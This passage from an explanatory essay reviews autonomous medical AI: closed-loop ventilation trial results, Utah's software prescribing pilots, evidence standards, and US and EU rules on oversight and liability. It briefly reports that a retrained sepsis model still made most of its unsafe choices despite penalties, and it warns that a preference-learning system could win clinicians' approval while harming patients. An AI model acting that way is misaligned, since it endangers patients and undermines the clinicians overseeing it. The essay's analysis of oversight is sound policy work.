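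Feedback also lets the system correct for errors in its estimates. Suppose SpO2 is 88%, the target is 94%, and the software assumes that adding 10 percentage points of oxygen to the air supply raises SpO2 by 3 points, when the real figure for this patient is 2. It adds 20 points of oxygen, and SpO2 rises to 92% instead of 94%. The next adjustment brings it to about 93.3%, and the one after that to 93.8%. Although the software overestimated the effect by half, each adjustment removes two-thirds of the remaining gap. Feedback fails if the real effect is more than twice the assumed one, because each correction then overshoots the target by more than the original gap. Limits on the size of each adjustment guard against this.

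Feedback does not correct sensor errors, so if the oximeter reads too high, the patient's oxygen saturation stays below the target. The largest trial of the system excluded patients with unreliable oximeter readings, for example because of carbon monoxide or sickle cell disease, but its listed exclusions do not include dark skin.

### Results of a large randomized trial

*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports the ACTiVE trial, which included 1,201 patients in seven Dutch and Swiss intensive-care units. The trial randomly assigned each patient to INTELLiVENT-ASV, an automated mode, or to a conventional mode that staff adjusted under a strict protocol.

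| | Closed loop | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Median days alive and off the ventilator, out of 28 | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Died within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Days on the ventilator, survivors | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Severely low blood oxygen | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Needed rescue treatment, such as lying face down | 14.4% | 20.3% |

None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Closed-loop patients did spend more time with settings in a favorable range, but the team had enough data to measure this in only 13% of patients.

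The trial makes a large harm from automated modes unlikely, but it doesn't show that they are as safe as conventional care, so The Bottom Line's conclusion that it establishes their safety is a little too strong. The team designed the trial to detect a gain of 1.5 ventilator-free days, and the interval for the risk of death runs from 14% lower to 25% higher with automated modes. Since mortality was 36.5% under conventional care, that range corresponds to mortality of about 32% to 43% under automated modes.

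Still, the conventional group received a high standard of care. Staff checked at least three times a day whether patients could manage with less support, and the hospitals were interested enough in ventilation to join such a trial. A closed loop that does about as well as these staff may do better than usual care where skilled staff are scarce. It may also save work, but the trial's main results do not address this.

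The ventilator could reduce its support and run a 30-minute test of whether the patient could breathe with very little help. If the patient struggled, it restored the earlier settings. Clinicians still decided whether to remove the breathing tube, which is harder to reverse because staff may have to put the tube back in an emergency.

*Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Agent Ventilator Decision Support with Contextual Bandit Preference Learning* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that changes the same settings only after a clinician accepts the change. Language models propose each change, and fixed rules check it for safety. One round took about five minutes on a local computer. The team compared the proposals with settings in past records and had experts rate 100 rounds, in which the best version scored 4.11 out of 5. The system also learns each clinician's preferences from the proposals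 they accept, so its ratings could improve even if those preferences were bad for patients. The evidence for the ventilator that acts without approval is therefore much stronger than the evidence for this system.

### Utah's prescription renewals

A Utah law lets the state suspend some rules for a limited time while a company tests an AI product. The first medical pilot to attract wide attention, launched in January 2026, lets Doctronic's software renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software checks a prescription database and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and whether the medicine is working. It then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. It cannot start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

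A second pilot, which began on October 5, goes further than renewals by letting software from Nolla Health choose a patient's first acne prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the stages of the renewal pilot, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes those of the acne pilot.

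| | Renewals (Doctronic) | Acne (Nolla) |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 192 at the start | 8, all applied to the skin |
| Physician approves each prescription | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews each one afterwards | Next 1,000 | Next 400 |
| After that | 5–10% checked monthly | At least 10% checked monthly |

A Doctronic founder described the first stage differently to Fortune (2026), saying that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication. The agreement's drug list has nine categories, so that would mean 2,250 reviews instead of 250. The difference matters most for rarely used but risky drugs. Only five of the 192 drugs are in the category for preventing blood clots, and the first 250 patients might include very few who take them.

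Results from the first five months came out in May. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. At these rates, the software would have issued six or seven renewals per 100 requests that the reviewing physician did not support.

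In an update about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that there were no serious safety incidents and that these disagreements were rated from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". But the sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. If they saw the software's recommendation before deciding, automation bias may have raised the agreement rate. Agreement also does not show that patients' blood pressure or blood sugar was under control.

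Before the launch, Doctronic cited a much higher figure of 99.2%, the share of 500 urgent-care cases in which its software's treatment plan matched the clinician's. The company's founders co-wrote the study. Urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription, so the figure gave the state little information about the pilot. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted in March that evidence from before the launch was limited and that nobody planned an independent evaluation, though the state has since begun one.

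### The medical board's objection

In April, 11 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. They argued mainly that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and make sure the medicine still works. Without those checks, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for years.

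The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the usual standard of care. This is a good answer about the first stage, but the board was worried about software renewing prescriptions without a physician's approval. The state also promised to begin the later stages only if the earlier ones proved safe.

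A better defense of the later stages is that the board compared the software with ideal care. Doctronic's proposal notes that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and that all but five Utah counties have too few primary-care physicians in at least part of the county. Refusing to delegate renewals also has risks, because a patient who cannot get one may stop taking a blood thinner and have a stroke. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) defends the pilot mainly on grounds of access and cost.

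The board has a stronger case about feedback. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but the software cannot. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so asking the patient will not reveal that the drug has stopped working. The state could require a recent reading before each such renewal. A randomized trial could then compare patients' blood pressure, missed doses and hospital admissions under software and ordinary renewals.

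### A short list of acne drugs

The acne pilot is much narrower. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that it covers only adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes people who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems, among others. The software scores facial photographs, combines the score with medical history and picks a cream or gel. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients check in every week and that those who are not improving go to a clinician.

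The state also seems to have learned from the dispute over renewals. Nolla met the licensing board before the launch, and a physician the board chose oversees the reviews. The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, still objects that AI should not practice medicine on its own, and doubts that it can meet the standards for doctors.

To move to the next stage, Nolla's software must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", meaning patients who must not get the drug without a physician's decision (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). But 100 patients are too few to test the second condition well. If 10 of the 100 were hard stops and the software caught all 10, it might still miss up to about 26% of such patients in the long run.

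Checking a sample is also a weak way to find rare errors. Suppose the software issues 400 prescriptions a month and gets 1 in 200 wrong. A physician who checks 40 of them will come across an error in about one month out of five. That rate of checking is probably acceptable for a cream that might cause peeling, particularly since patients can report the problem themselves, but it would be hard to defend for blood thinners.

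Nolla says its software agreed with doctors in more than 96% of internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. No results from the software's use with Utah patients appear to have been published by early December 2026. The renewal pilot was still in its first stage in mid-2026, so its published results come from prescriptions that a physician approved. No public evidence from Utah yet shows how patients fare when software prescribes without a physician's approval.

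### Matching the evidence to the authority

Letting software act without approval is easier to defend when its mistakes show up quickly, when someone can undo them, when it has few options, and when a trial has tested it. Closed-loop ventilation does well on all four. The acne pilot does well on the first three, although a cream takes weeks to work. Prescription renewals cover many more drugs, and the harm from a wrong one may stay hidden for months.

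Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, similarly proposes that the evidence required "should rise with the immediacy and irreversibility of the action". The ladder has six rungs, and good results on a higher rung do not make up for failure on a lower one. The table applies the ladder to a one-off decision in sepsis, whether to start vasopressin now, and its last column gives the position of OVISS, the vasopressin model.

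| Rung | Question | Vasopressin model |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem match the clinical decision? | Partly; the reward favors a drug that raises blood pressure |
| Identification | Can past records support the comparison? | Doubtful; they lack key facts about the infection |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Yes, according to off-policy evaluation |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Not reliably; two-hour steps removed statistical significance |
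| Prospective study | Does it help in practice? | Not tested |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after launch? | Not in use |

The decision is immediate and only partly reversible. Staff can stop the drug, but they cannot undo damage to a patient's gut or fingers from an hour of poor blood supply. Feedback does not help much either, because blood pressure responds within minutes but staff learn whether the patient survives only weeks later, when it is too late to adjust the treatment. By Zhao's test, the model may be worth a clinician's attention but is far from ready to act alone.

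Other parts of sepsis care suit a closed loop better. A pump could adjust norepinephrine every few minutes to keep mean arterial pressure near 65 mm Hg, much as the ventilator adjusts oxygen. It would need its own trial, but it would only have to reach a target that a clinician had chosen. Deciding whether 65 is the right target, or whether to add a second drug, would still require an estimate of the effect on survival.

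Zhao also warns against expressing absolute prohibitions as large negative rewards, because gains elsewhere can outweigh them. The retrained AI Clinician, for example, still made most of its unsafe choices despite the penalty for them. Utah's pilots use fixed limits instead. If the limit works as intended, Doctronic's software cannot renew an opioid, whatever the expected benefit.

The ladder is one researcher's proposal, and it does not specify how much evidence software needs for each level of authority. People could agree on every row of the table and still disagree about whether software should handle acne cream prescriptions without approval. The ladder is useful for keeping people from treating a good score on past records as proof that patients benefit.

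### When US law treats advice as a medical device

US law draws a line between software that a clinician can check and software that a clinician has to trust. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device, and so needs no FDA review, if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns or signals from devices that monitor the body.
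2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

A closed-loop ventilator falls outside the exemption because it controls treatment directly. Nolla's software conflicts with the first condition because it analyzes photographs to assess a disease. Once it issues prescriptions by itself, it also has no professional to advise. Utah cannot waive federal law, but the FDA told reporters in January that the renewal pilot was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported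 in July that the agency had signaled it did not plan to intervene.

For treatment models, the fourth condition is usually the hardest to meet. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA asks developers to explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it uses, how it works and how they tested it. Developers who want the exemption therefore have a reason to disclose these facts even after the source-attribute requirement ends. Software for urgent decisions, such as starting a vasopressor in septic shock, does not qualify because the clinician may not have time to review the basis of the advice.

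The FDA has become more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation. Its 2022 guidance excluded such software from the exemption and favored a list of options. Under the 2026 version, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This change would not cover advice on when to start vasopressin, because starting and waiting are both accepted practice. There is little evidence that lists protect patients. In the experiment with 228 physicians, those who saw one recommended treatment chose at least as well as those who saw several options.

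The exemption depends on whether a clinician can review the basis of the advice, but no one has to show that clinicians who review it catch the errors. A doctor could read a complete description of the vasopressin model and still be unable to tell whether confounding had produced its estimate. Software classed as a device is still allowed, but the FDA can demand evidence that it is safe and effective, which is more useful here than a chance to read the explanation.

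### Human oversight in the EU

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while they are in use. Most AI that guides treatment will count as high-risk, because EU law treats it as a medical device that an outside body must assess. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risk, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

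Nothing in the Act's list requires a clinician to approve each decision. A self-adjusting ventilator could comply if staff understood it, monitored it and could switch it off. A system whose recommendations a doctor signs without time to consider them might not comply, although it would satisfy a rule that required only a signature.

The EU AI Act's definition of AI does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. A ventilator that relies on fixed formulas may therefore not be subject to the human-oversight requirements in Article 14, while one that learned the same behavior from data would be. Medical-device law applies to both ventilators.

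These duties were due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to August 2, 2028.

### Who is liable

In a US malpractice case, the usual question is whether the clinician acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have. Following or rejecting software's advice does not settle that question by itself. A doctor who starts vasopressin early on a model's recommendation, against local practice, is therefore more exposed to liability if the patient is harmed than one who ignores the model and treats the patient as usual. This encourages doctors to follow software only when its advice matches their own judgment, in which case it cannot improve their decisions. The incentive could reverse if a tool became part of standard care, since a doctor would then need a good reason to ignore it.

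The manufacturer may be liable if the software was defective or its warnings were inadequate. A new EU product-liability directive explicitly defines software as a product and covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026.

When no clinician makes the decision, the parties have to settle in advance who is responsible for harm. Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's licensing board, asked who would be liable if a renewal harmed a patient. Under the agreement, Doctronic is responsible for operating and monitoring the system, patients keep their right to sue, and the company must cover claims against the state agencies involved. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance for the software. The state's only promise is not to enforce certain rules on professional conduct.

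The acne prescriptions are less straightforward, because each one carries the name of a clinician who did not write it. Holland & Knight note that Utah's new agreements do not shield the companies or their clinicians from liability, or change the professional standard of care. In the final stage, physicians look at only one in ten prescriptions, but the named clinician could be answerable for any of them.
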